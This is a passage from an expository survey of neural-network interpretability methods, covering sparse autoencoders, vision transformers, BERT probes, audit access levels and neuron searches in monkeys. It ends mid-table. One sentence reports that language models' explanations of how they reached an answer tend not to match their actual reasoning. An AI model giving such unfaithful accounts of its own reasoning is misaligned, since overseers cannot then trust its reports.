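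Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue instead that the gaps arise because a curve's orientation varies continuously, while neurons and dictionary items both divide it into slices. They grouped directions into blocks and limited the number of active blocks rather than active items, so that one block could represent a feature with several dimensions. In GoogLeNet, a single block responded to curves of every orientation. Its activations traced a closed loop as the curve rotated, and three patterns that repeat one, two and three times per full turn accounted for 89 percent of their variation.

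Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also applied the method to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16. One block covered both cabbages and cauliflowers, and MACO pictures made for different points within it changed smoothly from leaves to florets. If many features are like this, an item covers only part of its feature, so a single picture can't fully describe that feature. In a test with artificial data, blocks also recovered known features much better than a sparse autoencoder did. But the researchers generated those data from the same assumptions as their method, so the test doesn't show that real features have this form.

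### Dictionaries for vision-language models

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also applies sparse autoencoders to larger models, training them on patch activations from vision transformers such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Given a patch of interest, researchers can use the autoencoder's units to find similar patches in other images, which suggest a feature to test.

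*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each CLIP neuron or dictionary item by the similarity of the images that activate it. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with another vision network, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. In a study with 71 people, participants compared two sets of images and chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on one thing 79 percent of the time.

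In every layer tested, the best neuron scored 0.01. The best items scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in ordinary dictionaries with as many items as neurons, and 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times larger. This probably exaggerates the difference. The score scales each unit's activations from 0 to 1, so an image with an average activation can still count heavily for a neuron, while most items are exactly zero for most images. Most of the "neurons" were also coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect features to align with these coordinates.

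The study's intervention is better evidence that the items matter. It used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Fixing one item's activation at a chosen value in every image patch could add a concept to LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language model.

Results for items in other networks are more mixed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a convolutional network that classifies aircraft. Blurring the image regions that activated selected items reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random regions did. But the items were only partly interpretable, and some may still have been polysemantic.

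*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that many dictionary items in vision-language models were rarely active or responded to inconsistent patterns. The researchers removed these, grouped the rest into 64 clusters, and strengthened the clusters relevant to each question. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on a visual reasoning benchmark from 78.5 to 81.6 percent. With LLaVA, judgements of distance improved, but counting accuracy fell by 8.3 points. The researchers also trained other components, so the gains don't come from the dictionary alone.

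### General and specific features in the same layer

An autoencoder's dictionary can contain both general and specific features from a single layer. In layer mixed3b, one channel detects boundaries and responds more strongly when one side is fur. Gorton's autoencoder split this channel into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries with fur. The two form a hierarchy of abstraction rather than composition, because the network need not compute the specific feature from the general one.

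Larger dictionaries often replace one general item with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The split could reveal real distinctions in the network, but the training objective can also favour splitting when no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 items had a lower total of error and penalty than the best two-item dictionary.

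Dictionary size complicates comparisons between layers. Gorton's dictionary for the first layer had twice as many items as the layer had neurons, and the one for mixed3b had eight times as many. If the mixed3b items were more specific, the larger dictionary could be part of the reason.

Another problem, absorption, arises when one feature implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Suppose a poodle produces the activations w₁ + w₂ and a dog of any other breed produces w₁, with w₁ and w₂ at right angles. Poodles appear in 5 percent of images and other breeds in 20 percent. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every image exactly.

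| | Separate items | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the dog item | w₁ | w₁ |
| Direction of the poodle item | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
| Items active for a poodle | Dog and poodle | Poodle only |
| Average sparsity penalty, divided by λ | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

The sparsity penalty favours absorption, even though absorption leaves the dog item inactive for poodles. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty falls steadily as a dictionary moves from the solution without absorption to the one with it. Researchers can't see the error in top-activating examples, because every image that activates the dog item does show a dog. They have to look for dogs that don't activate it.

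Absorption also occurs in trained models. Shi and colleagues report a case from the language model Gemma-2-2B in which one item was active for most words beginning with S but not for "short". An item for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Removing that item sharply lowered the score of the correct letter, while removing any other item had little effect.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. They are trained to minimize the sum of errors from several reconstructions, for example one that uses only the first sixteenth of the dictionary items, others that use larger groups, and one that uses the whole dictionary. The first items therefore have to reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, which favors general features.

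If the first group contains only the dog item, its error for a poodle is ‖w₂‖² = 1 when the item is active and ‖w₁ + w₂‖² = 2 when it is not, so absorption now increases the error. But, as Shi and colleagues object, the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding general features in the first group doesn't show that the network organises its features this way.

### Do dictionaries find the network's own features?

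Experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), which Shi and colleagues discuss, suggest that a dictionary doesn't recover a network's basic features. If it did, a dictionary of another size should contain the same ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for the language model GPT-2. With only 2,304 directions of its own, and about four active at a time, the second autoencoder explained 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. Many of the original directions therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones, though the experiment didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the simpler ones.

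The random starting weights also affect which items a dictionary contains. In two smaller dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained from different starting weights, 94 percent of the items in one had a close match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the items that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and that those that did not recur had weak effects individually.

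A more serious objection is that people also find patterns in directions chosen at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences that strongly activated either a single coordinate of the language model BERT or a random direction. The annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. A language model could predict when the resulting dictionary items would be active almost as well (a score of 0.87) as it could for fully trained dictionaries (0.90).

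Shi and colleagues reply that the rest of each autoencoder was still trained, so these controls don't remove everything it learned. Interventions can also show differences that don't appear in the scores. In one test of a circuit in a language model, trained dictionaries controlled the model's behaviour much better than a dictionary with random directions. A network can store features in overlapping directions even if no autoencoder finds them, so these failures of the method don't rule out superposition.

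Nearly all of these tests used language models, so they may not apply equally to vision. There is some evidence that the space covered by a group of unstable items is more reliable than the items themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable items lay in similar low-dimensional regions from one training run to the next. This would make sense if some features have several dimensions, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues propose for curves. Two training runs could then divide the range of orientations at different points and still cover all of it.

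## Do transformers and language models keep the same order?

Early neurons in a convolutional network can't respond to a large object as a whole, because each one is wired to only a small patch of the image. Some of the order from edges to objects could therefore come from the wiring, whatever the network learns. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models and many image networks, don't have this limit, so if their early layers still hold mostly simple features, small receptive fields can't be the reason.

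### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer works on a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and square patches of the image in a vision transformer. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a vector of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and classifies the image from that token's final vector.

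Attention moves information between tokens. For tokens i and j, an attention head computes a score s(i, j) from their two vectors, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a(i, j) = e^s(i, j) / Σ e^s(i, m)

The sum runs over all tokens m. Token i then receives a weighted sum of information from every token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. These weights depend on what the tokens contain, whereas a convolution uses the same weights for every image. Attention weights are also never exactly zero, so a neuron can depend on the whole image after a single attention step, and the theoretical receptive field is the same size in every layer.

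After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. In ViT-B/16, it expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function similar to ReLU, and reduces the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate numbers are the closest counterpart to the neurons of a convolutional network.

Attention and feed-forward layers add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. Suppose layer 1 detects a vertical edge and adds 2w to the stream, where w is a unit vector. If everything else in the stream is at right angles to w, a neuron in layer 10 that computes x·w from the stream x still gets 2. A feature that is readable in layer 10 may therefore have been there since layer 1.

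### How far attention reaches

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, uses attention distance as a counterpart to receptive field size. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A head that gives a weight of 0.8 to the patch itself and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away has an attention distance of 32 pixels. A head that gives all its weight to patches 32 pixels away has the same attention distance, so the measure doesn't distinguish these two very different patterns. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image has an attention distance of a little under 120 pixels.

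Attention distance increased with depth, but some heads in the lowest layers already combined information from across the image, while others stayed local. This local attention was less pronounced when a ResNet processed the image first, which suggests it serves a similar function to early convolutions.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found the same mixture when they averaged attention distances over 5,000 images. The two lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global. These transformers had been trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. When the researchers trained large transformers only on ImageNet, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate. Convolutional networks have local processing built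 in, but a transformer apparently has to learn it from a lot of data. The comparison doesn't prove that the missing local heads caused the lower accuracy, because training on less data can hurt a network in other ways.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether local and global heads produce different features. They compared the output of groups of heads from the first block with the output of a ResNet's lower layers. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

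Above the first layer, attention distance no longer measures how much of the image a neuron uses, because nearby tokens may already contain information from far away. Raghu and colleagues therefore also measured effective receptive fields, using gradients averaged over all channels and 32 images. The vision transformer's lower layers had larger fields than the ResNet's. Field size grew gradually through the ResNet, but the transformer's fields became much more global about halfway through.

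At every stage, each token depended especially strongly on the patch at its own position, because the residual stream carries each patch's original vector upwards. When Raghu and colleagues measured the output of attention before it was added to the stream, the dependence on that patch was far weaker.

A neuron's activations can also stay local even though its inputs are global. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B/16 that seems to respond to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active at nearly all the image patches showing gravel but not at those showing the lizard. They found similarly local activations in deep layers except the last, where a neuron for shopping carts was about equally active across the whole image.

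To test this change in the last layer, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier normally used on the class token and applied it to the other tokens, one at a time. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.8 percent with a single patch's token, compared with the normal 84.2 percent, so by the end almost every patch's token carries the identity of the main object. This is compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that tokens in the final block still resemble the patches at their own positions, because a vector of 768 numbers can hold both the class of the image and traces of the original patch.

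### Pictures of neurons in vision transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues made feature visualisations by maximising a neuron's total activation over all patches. They penalised total variation and applied random shifts, colour changes and noise. The method worked for the 3,072 neurons inside the feed-forward layers. For the vectors that attention uses to compute scores and pass on information, it produced mostly fine noise, and early and late layers looked alike. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that these smaller vectors hold too many features for each number to have a clear meaning, as in superposition.

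In a vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, the pictures of feed-forward neurons progressed with depth from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects. Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the method to 38 models of several designs. They did not count how many neurons in each layer fit the progression, so their evidence is similar to that in the first descriptions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

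CLIP had more abstract neurons. One in layer 10 responded to images connected with death, and another to a wide range of scenes connected with music. The images that activate such a neuron need not share a shape or texture. Ghiasi and colleagues found simpler features, tied to distinct objects and shapes, in models trained only on images. This suggests that CLIP's abstraction came from its training on captions and not just from the depth of the network.

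A later comparison separates training from architecture more clearly. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, applied the same technique to randomly chosen neurons in five transformers of the same size. Early layers usually responded to low-level patterns in all five. The later layers differed:

| Model | Training | Late neurons seem to respond to |
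|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | Naming what is in the image | Specific textures |
| MAE | Restoring missing patches | Specific textures |
| SAM | Marking out regions | Specific textures |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | Objects and other meaningful things |
| DINOv2 | Learning from images without labels | Complex abstract shapes |

A late layer in a transformer, like one in a self-supervised convolutional network, therefore need not consist mainly of object detectors. The result for the ImageNet-21K model is more surprising, because that model was trained on object labels. However, Ramtoula and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and texture may be the easiest part of an object for the search to generate.

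Ramtoula and colleagues also made pictures from a transformer with random weights, to check that the patterns came from training and not from the architecture or the search. Most earlier surveys of layers lacked this valuable control. But Ramtoula and colleagues did not measure how much the random transformer's pictures differed from the others, so the control supports the claim only as far as a viewer can see the difference.

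Their tests of what information each layer provides are easier to evaluate. They trained a small network to solve 19 tasks using the activations of the ImageNet-21K transformer, with 800 labelled training images per task. Most of the natural tasks involve naming what is in a photograph, the specialised tasks use satellite and medical images, and the structured tasks involve counting objects or judging distance and position. The table shows accuracy in percent.

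| Blocks used | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 56.5 |
| First 6 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 55.2 |
| Last 6 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 47.3 |
| Every second block | 78.9 | 85.5 | 56.2 |

Using only every second block barely reduced performance, so the losses in the two middle rows come from which blocks were missing rather than how many. The later blocks are much better for naming objects, as the standard answer would predict, but the earlier blocks are better for counting and judging positions. The residual stream could carry this information to the last layer, but apparently later layers overwrite some of it or make it harder to extract.

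### Labelling features in every layer

The most systematic evidence on vision transformers comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer of three models: an ordinary image classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. Researchers labelled about 6,600 of the learned features by hand, 200 from each layer, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture and object. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects became more prominent later, with similar patterns in all three models.

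The early items seemed impossible to interpret until the researchers marked the patches where each was most active. Many are active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so showing the whole image doesn't reveal what they respond to. One item in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within a single patch. Small features in a vision transformer therefore depend on how an arbitrary grid divides the image, whereas a convolution can apply the same filter at overlapping positions.

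Other features respond to a position in the image regardless of what appears there, so they don't fit into a sequence from edges to objects. In early layers, such a feature may be active along a single row or column of patches, while in deeper layers the active areas are more diffuse. Transformers need position information because attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so designers add a position signal to each token.

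The researchers also rated 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed a dictionary item or a single neuron, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the items easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers than at either end. Some items in the middle layers represented the narrow space between two objects, or the point where parallel lines seem to meet. The displays included the class labels of the top images, which may have made items in the late layers easier to name.

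### Passing features on and combining them

If two consecutive layers both have a feature for whiskers, the second may have computed nothing new, because skip connections carry features forward from earlier layers. Raghu and colleagues found that what these connections carry contributes much more to the result of each step, relative to the step's own output, in vision transformers than in ResNets. Distant layers also had much more similar activations in transformers than in ResNets. When the researchers trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing the skip connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4 percent.

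*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces single features through the layers. To estimate how much an item u in one layer affects the class score m through an item d in the next, the researchers calculated

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where u′ is the item's median activation over the dataset. If raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, raising d by 1 raises the score by 2, and u is 3 above its median, the effect is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Starting from the output, they kept the items with the largest effects in each layer and so obtained a circuit for one image.

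In the circuit for a tabby cat, items for whiskers appear in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. An item for whiskers and another for a cat's eye in layer 8 then contribute to one for a cat's face in layer 9. The early layers mostly pass a feature on, while the step to layer 9 looks like composition. In a circuit for a street sign, the first three layers represent the lettering as stripes, then diagonal lines, then curves, and items for letters and numerals appear in the fourth.

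To check the circuits, the researchers switched off the chosen items in one layer and measured the items in later layers. In the image classifier, this lowered the later activations by about 54 percent on average across circuit sizes, compared with 36 percent for circuits made of random items. So later features do depend on the earlier ones in their circuit. But the method averages each item over all patches to keep the circuits small, so it can't show whether the eye has to be in the right place relative to the whiskers. GoogLeNet's car and dog-head circuits provide better evidence on arrangement.

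### The receptive field of a neuron in a language model

A language model that predicts the next token lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. From the first attention step on, the theoretical receptive field of a neuron at a given token is the whole text up to that point. The more useful counterpart of a receptive field is the set of preceding tokens that actually change the neuron's activation. We can measure the effect of token j by replacing it:

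Δ(j) = a(text) − a(text with token j replaced).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 at the last word of "The river rose until it reached the bank". If replacing "river" lowers the activation to 0.5 and replacing "until" lowers it only to 3.9, the neuron's field includes "river" but not "until". Unlike a convolutional neuron's field, this one can skip most of the nearby input. As with covering patches of an image, the method can miss a token if another token is enough to activate the neuron by itself.

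As with images, a large receptive field doesn't make a feature complex. A neuron that detects French text might respond to hundreds of tokens, although a few common words would be enough to identify the language.

### From parts of speech to meaning in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for an order from simple to complex features in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They kept its weights fixed and trained probes to label words and phrases from the vectors BERT produced for them. The eight tasks included identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

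They located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer number, using these weights, shows where the probe found the most useful information. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ(l) from adding layer l. The expected layer is

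Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l).

If a probe's score is 80 without context and rises to 90, 94 and 95 as the first three layers are added in turn, the gains are 10, 4 and 1. The expected layer is (1·10 + 2·4 + 3·1)/15 = 1.4.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference. The 12-layer version showed roughly the same order. This resembles the progression in image networks, because the early tasks depend mostly on a word and its neighbours and the later ones on the meaning of the sentence.

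The two measures give quite different depths, however. Most of the gain in accuracy came from layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that probes can get many easy examples right from simple statistics, and only the hard ones need the higher layers. For example, a probe could correctly label 89 percent of parts of speech from the words alone.

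Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them. For two tasks about the roles and relations of things in a sentence, the layer weights were almost uniform. The average layer number is a poor measure of where such widely spread information is, because uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give an average of 12, the same as a feature found only in layer 12.

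The order also holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", or beaten, they labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Here information about meaning seems to have corrected a simpler decision. The probes suggest this but can't prove it, because they don't show which information BERT uses.

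### From concepts to the next word

BERT is small and old by current standards, and it was not built to write text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that does. Its method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer l, the researchers calculated the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the stream in the final layer:

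J(l) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(l).

The average covers 1,000 texts. For each token, it includes the final vectors at that token and all later tokens. Multiplying an activation by J(l) and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the highest-scoring words made little sense. In the layers after that, they often named abstract concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the output. When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the words included "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count, and others related to thought and consciousness. In the last few layers, the highest-scoring words shifted from these concepts to the token the model was about to write.

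So the most abstract content in this model is in the middle, and the last layers do the more concrete work of choosing a word. GoogLeNet's pictures also stopped becoming clearer before the output, though for a different and less certain reason. A network's last layers have to produce whatever its training rewards. A classifier has to produce the name of an object, which is a complex feature of the input, but a language model may only have to produce something simple, such as a comma.

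The lens finds only concepts that match a single token and make the model more likely to output that token, so the first third of the layers may still hold features even though the lens's readings there are noisy. For example, an early layer could clearly represent "this word is a verb" without making the word "verb" more likely. The lens can therefore locate one kind of abstract content by layer, but not the simple features that would come before it.

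### One neuron, several plausible meanings

Collecting top-activating examples works for text as it does for images, but the results can depend heavily on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, whose annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, ran the same neurons on four collections of text with 624,712 sentences in total. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a different meaning in each of three collections:

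| Source of the sentences | What the top examples have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report a historical event |
| Novels | Someone takes out or hands over an object |

A researcher with only the first collection would have had good reason to call this a neuron for song titles. The neuron was not unusual, since the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

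Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction come from a different region for each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so any small group at the edge of a region is likely to share a theme, whether or not the neuron represents that theme.

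Some of the patterns hold across collections. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 23 to 30 percent of the cases tested. In about 6 percent of cases, it changed in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with the 3 percent or so we would expect if the patterns in the two collections were unrelated.

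The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream (the final vector of BERT's class token), and features need not line up with these coordinates. Neurons inside the feed-forward layers might give more consistent results. Still, the study provides a simple check that also applies to images, which is to compare a neuron's top examples from two very different datasets. If both sets suggest the same feature, the interpretation is much safer.

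### Why the best text is hard to compute

Activation maximisation wouldn't depend on a dataset, but it requires changing the input in small steps. This works for the brightness of a pixel but not for words, which are discrete. The search could instead adjust the vectors that represent the words, but the best vector may not match any word.

Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "dog" has (0, 1), and a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2). Among vectors of length 1, (0.71, 0.71) activates the neuron most, with an activation of about 0.21. Rounding this vector to the nearest word would give "cat" or "dog", but neither correctly describes what activates the neuron, because it is inactive for both words.

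Researchers can't try every text either, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten tokens. The gradient can help researchers choose which token to replace, but it describes only very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The remedies for noisy pictures are also hard to apply to text. Shifting an image by a few pixels hardly changes what it shows, but moving a word can change the meaning of a sentence. Researchers could use a second language model to keep the text natural, but this would have the same drawback as using an image generator.

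### What carries over from convolutional networks

Vision transformers also progress from simple to complex features, at least in that the proportion of complex features rises with depth. Pictures, hand-labelled items and tests of each layer's information all support this, and they have different weaknesses. Small receptive fields can't be the cause, since a transformer's first layer can use the whole image. A likelier reason is that early layers have had fewer steps to compute anything complicated. Individual features recur too. For example, the image classifier's autoencoder revealed curve detectors in the second layer that together cover all orientations.

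The depth at which features appear carries over less well. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of a ResNet with those of vision transformers by checking whether they treat the same images as similar. The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half matched about the next third. The transformer's final third was unlike any part of the ResNet.

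For language models, the similarity is looser. The evidence for BERT's progression from grammar to meaning comes from probes on whole layers, which is weaker than evidence of a progression among neurons would be, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that abstraction peaks before the last layer. In any transformer, researchers also have to distinguish the layer that first computes a feature from the layers that only carry it forward. Finding the earliest layer where a probe can read the feature helps locate where it is computed. To find where the network uses it, researchers have to remove the feature at different depths and see at which depth removing it no longer changes the output.

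## What access to the model does the method need?

Researchers can remove a feature at a chosen depth only if they can change the network's activations while it runs. Someone who sends questions to a commercial chatbot can read its answers but cannot see or change the activations that produced them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets people choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. White-box access lets people see everything inside the model, including weights, activations and gradients, and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives people information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as its training data and code.

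### What each method requires

The table lists the minimum access each method needs. A forward pass runs an input through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Method | Minimum access | What researchers have to run |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical receptive field | Architecture | Nothing, only a calculation |
| Top-activating examples | Activations | One forward pass per image |
| Measured receptive field | Activations | Thousands of forward passes per image |
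| Network Dissection | Activations | One forward pass per labelled image |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Forward passes on a large dataset, then training of a second network |
| Effective receptive field | Gradients, or activations and many more passes | One forward and one backward pass per image |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with a changed rule for ReLU | One forward and one backward pass per image |
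| Activation maximisation | Gradients, or activations and many more passes | Often thousands of forward and backward passes per picture |
| Switching off a neuron | Control over activations | One extra forward pass per test |
| Reading a circuit | Weights | Multiplication of weights, plus forward passes to study particular images |

Anyone with the weights and architecture can use every method in the table, because they can run the network themselves and compute its activations and gradients. Activations alone are enough to collect top-activating examples, measure receptive fields and train sparse autoencoders. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, among the techniques that need near white-box access, which is too strict for the subject of this report.

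A researcher can also estimate gradients from activations, but this takes far more computation. To estimate how one pixel affects a neuron, the researcher can brighten the pixel slightly, run the network again and divide the change in activation by the change in brightness. If brightening a pixel by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.05, the gradient is about 0.5. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one full gradient takes 150,528 extra forward passes, one for each colour value in the image, whereas a single backward pass would be enough. At this rate, the 2,560 steps used to make a picture in *Feature Visualization* would take about 385 million forward passes.

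### Why outputs alone can't locate a feature

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still hold a feature at different depths. Take an input of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1. Each network below has two layers of ReLU neurons, and its output is the activation in the second layer:

Network A: h = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), then y = ReLU(h).

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), then y = ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

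Network A detects the edge in layer 1 and copies the result in layer 2, while network B copies the pixels in layer 1 and detects the edge in layer 2. Copying works because ReLU leaves positive numbers and zero unchanged. Both networks output 0.7 for the input (0.2, 0.9), and their outputs match on every other input too. Someone who sees only y therefore cannot work out which layer holds the edge detector, however many inputs they try.

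The same trick works in larger networks. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so an engineer can insert a copying layer after any layer. This moves all later features one layer deeper without changing any output.

Outputs also can't show whether a feature has its own neuron. Suppose a layer has one neuron with activation a for cats and another with activation b for cars, and the network outputs a. A second network could have neurons with activations a + b and b, and subtract the second from the first to get the same output. This network has a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to both cats and cars, but the original network has none.

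These networks may be contrived, and training may rarely produce them. If all trained networks of a certain kind put edges in the first layer, we could reasonably guess that an unexamined network of that kind does too, but the guess would rest on networks that someone had already looked inside.

Someone who knows the architecture can learn somewhat more from the outputs. Brendel and Bethge needed only class scores to test whether a network's response to one part of an image depends on another part. If such a test on AlexNet showed an interaction between two parts 120 pixels apart, the network would have to combine them in conv4 or later, because conv3's theoretical receptive field is only 99 pixels wide. The test could not show which of those layers does so.

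### What outputs do show

The score for a class is the activation of an output neuron, so people with access to scores can study that neuron much like any other. They can collect the images with the highest "goldfish" scores, cover parts of these images, or search for a picture that raises the score. Many of the experiments on shape and texture, including those that used scrambled photographs and cats in elephant skin, also needed only outputs.

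A service that returns only the winning label is more limiting, because a search for a better image needs a score that rises gradually. Averaging noise images works with labels alone, but it fails for a class if none of the images receives that label. Borji and Lin found that this happened for more than half of the ImageNet classes.

Casper and colleagues warn that when a language model is asked how it reached an answer, its explanation tends not to match its actual reasoning. Even a sincere-sounding explanation would be no evidence about the model's layers unless the model could somehow observe them.

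### How neuroscientists manage without gradients

Researchers who study the brain can record the activity of some neurons, but they don't have a complete list of connection strengths and can't compute gradients. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the access that researchers have to artificial networks as "simply not possible in biological systems". Neuroscience is therefore a good test of how much researchers can learn from activations alone.

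Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for the preferred patterns of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. They used a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. The search then worked like selective breeding:

1. Show the monkey 40 images, each for a tenth of a second, and count the neuron's spikes in response to each.
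2. Keep the codes of the ten best images.
3. Make 30 new codes by mixing codes from the previous round, favouring those that produced more spikes, and changing some of their numbers at random.
4. Turn all 40 codes into images and repeat, for up to 250 rounds.

Each experiment took one to three hours. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and it almost always increased. The best synthetic image and the best natural image produced significantly different responses in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. For one neuron, the method repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Five of the ten natural photographs that excited this neuron most, out of 2,550, showed the head and torso of a monkey.

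Because monkeys tire and their neurons respond noisily, Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on artificial neurons, using only their activations. For the "goldfish" output of a version of AlexNet, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs scored 30.67 and the best of all 1.4 million scored 40.55. The search tested 10,000 synthetic images and found one that scored 72.42. It also found images that scored higher than the best ImageNet photograph for most neurons in the early, middle and late layers of several networks, though not reliably in the early layers of two Inception networks.

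The generator reduces the number of images the method needs, because the search adjusts 4,096 numbers that already describe plausible images instead of adjusting every pixel. Testing 10,000 images would not be enough to estimate the gradient over all the pixels of an ordinary-sized image even once. The method also tolerates noise. When Xiao and Kreiman simulated neurons that fired only about five times for a good image, it still found images that activated around half the neurons more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, in all the layers they tested except the deepest.

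But the generator also influences what the pictures show. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same neurons in macaques, each with a different generator. One generator mostly produces textures without whole objects, and the other produces realistic objects. At one recording site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first search ended with a curved brown surface and the second with a birdlike creature on grass. The two pictures excited the site about equally, and the creature's neck had a curved edge like that of the brown surface. A researcher with only the object generator might have reported that the site responds to birds.

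The table shows how many searches significantly raised the firing rate. V4 lies between V1 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
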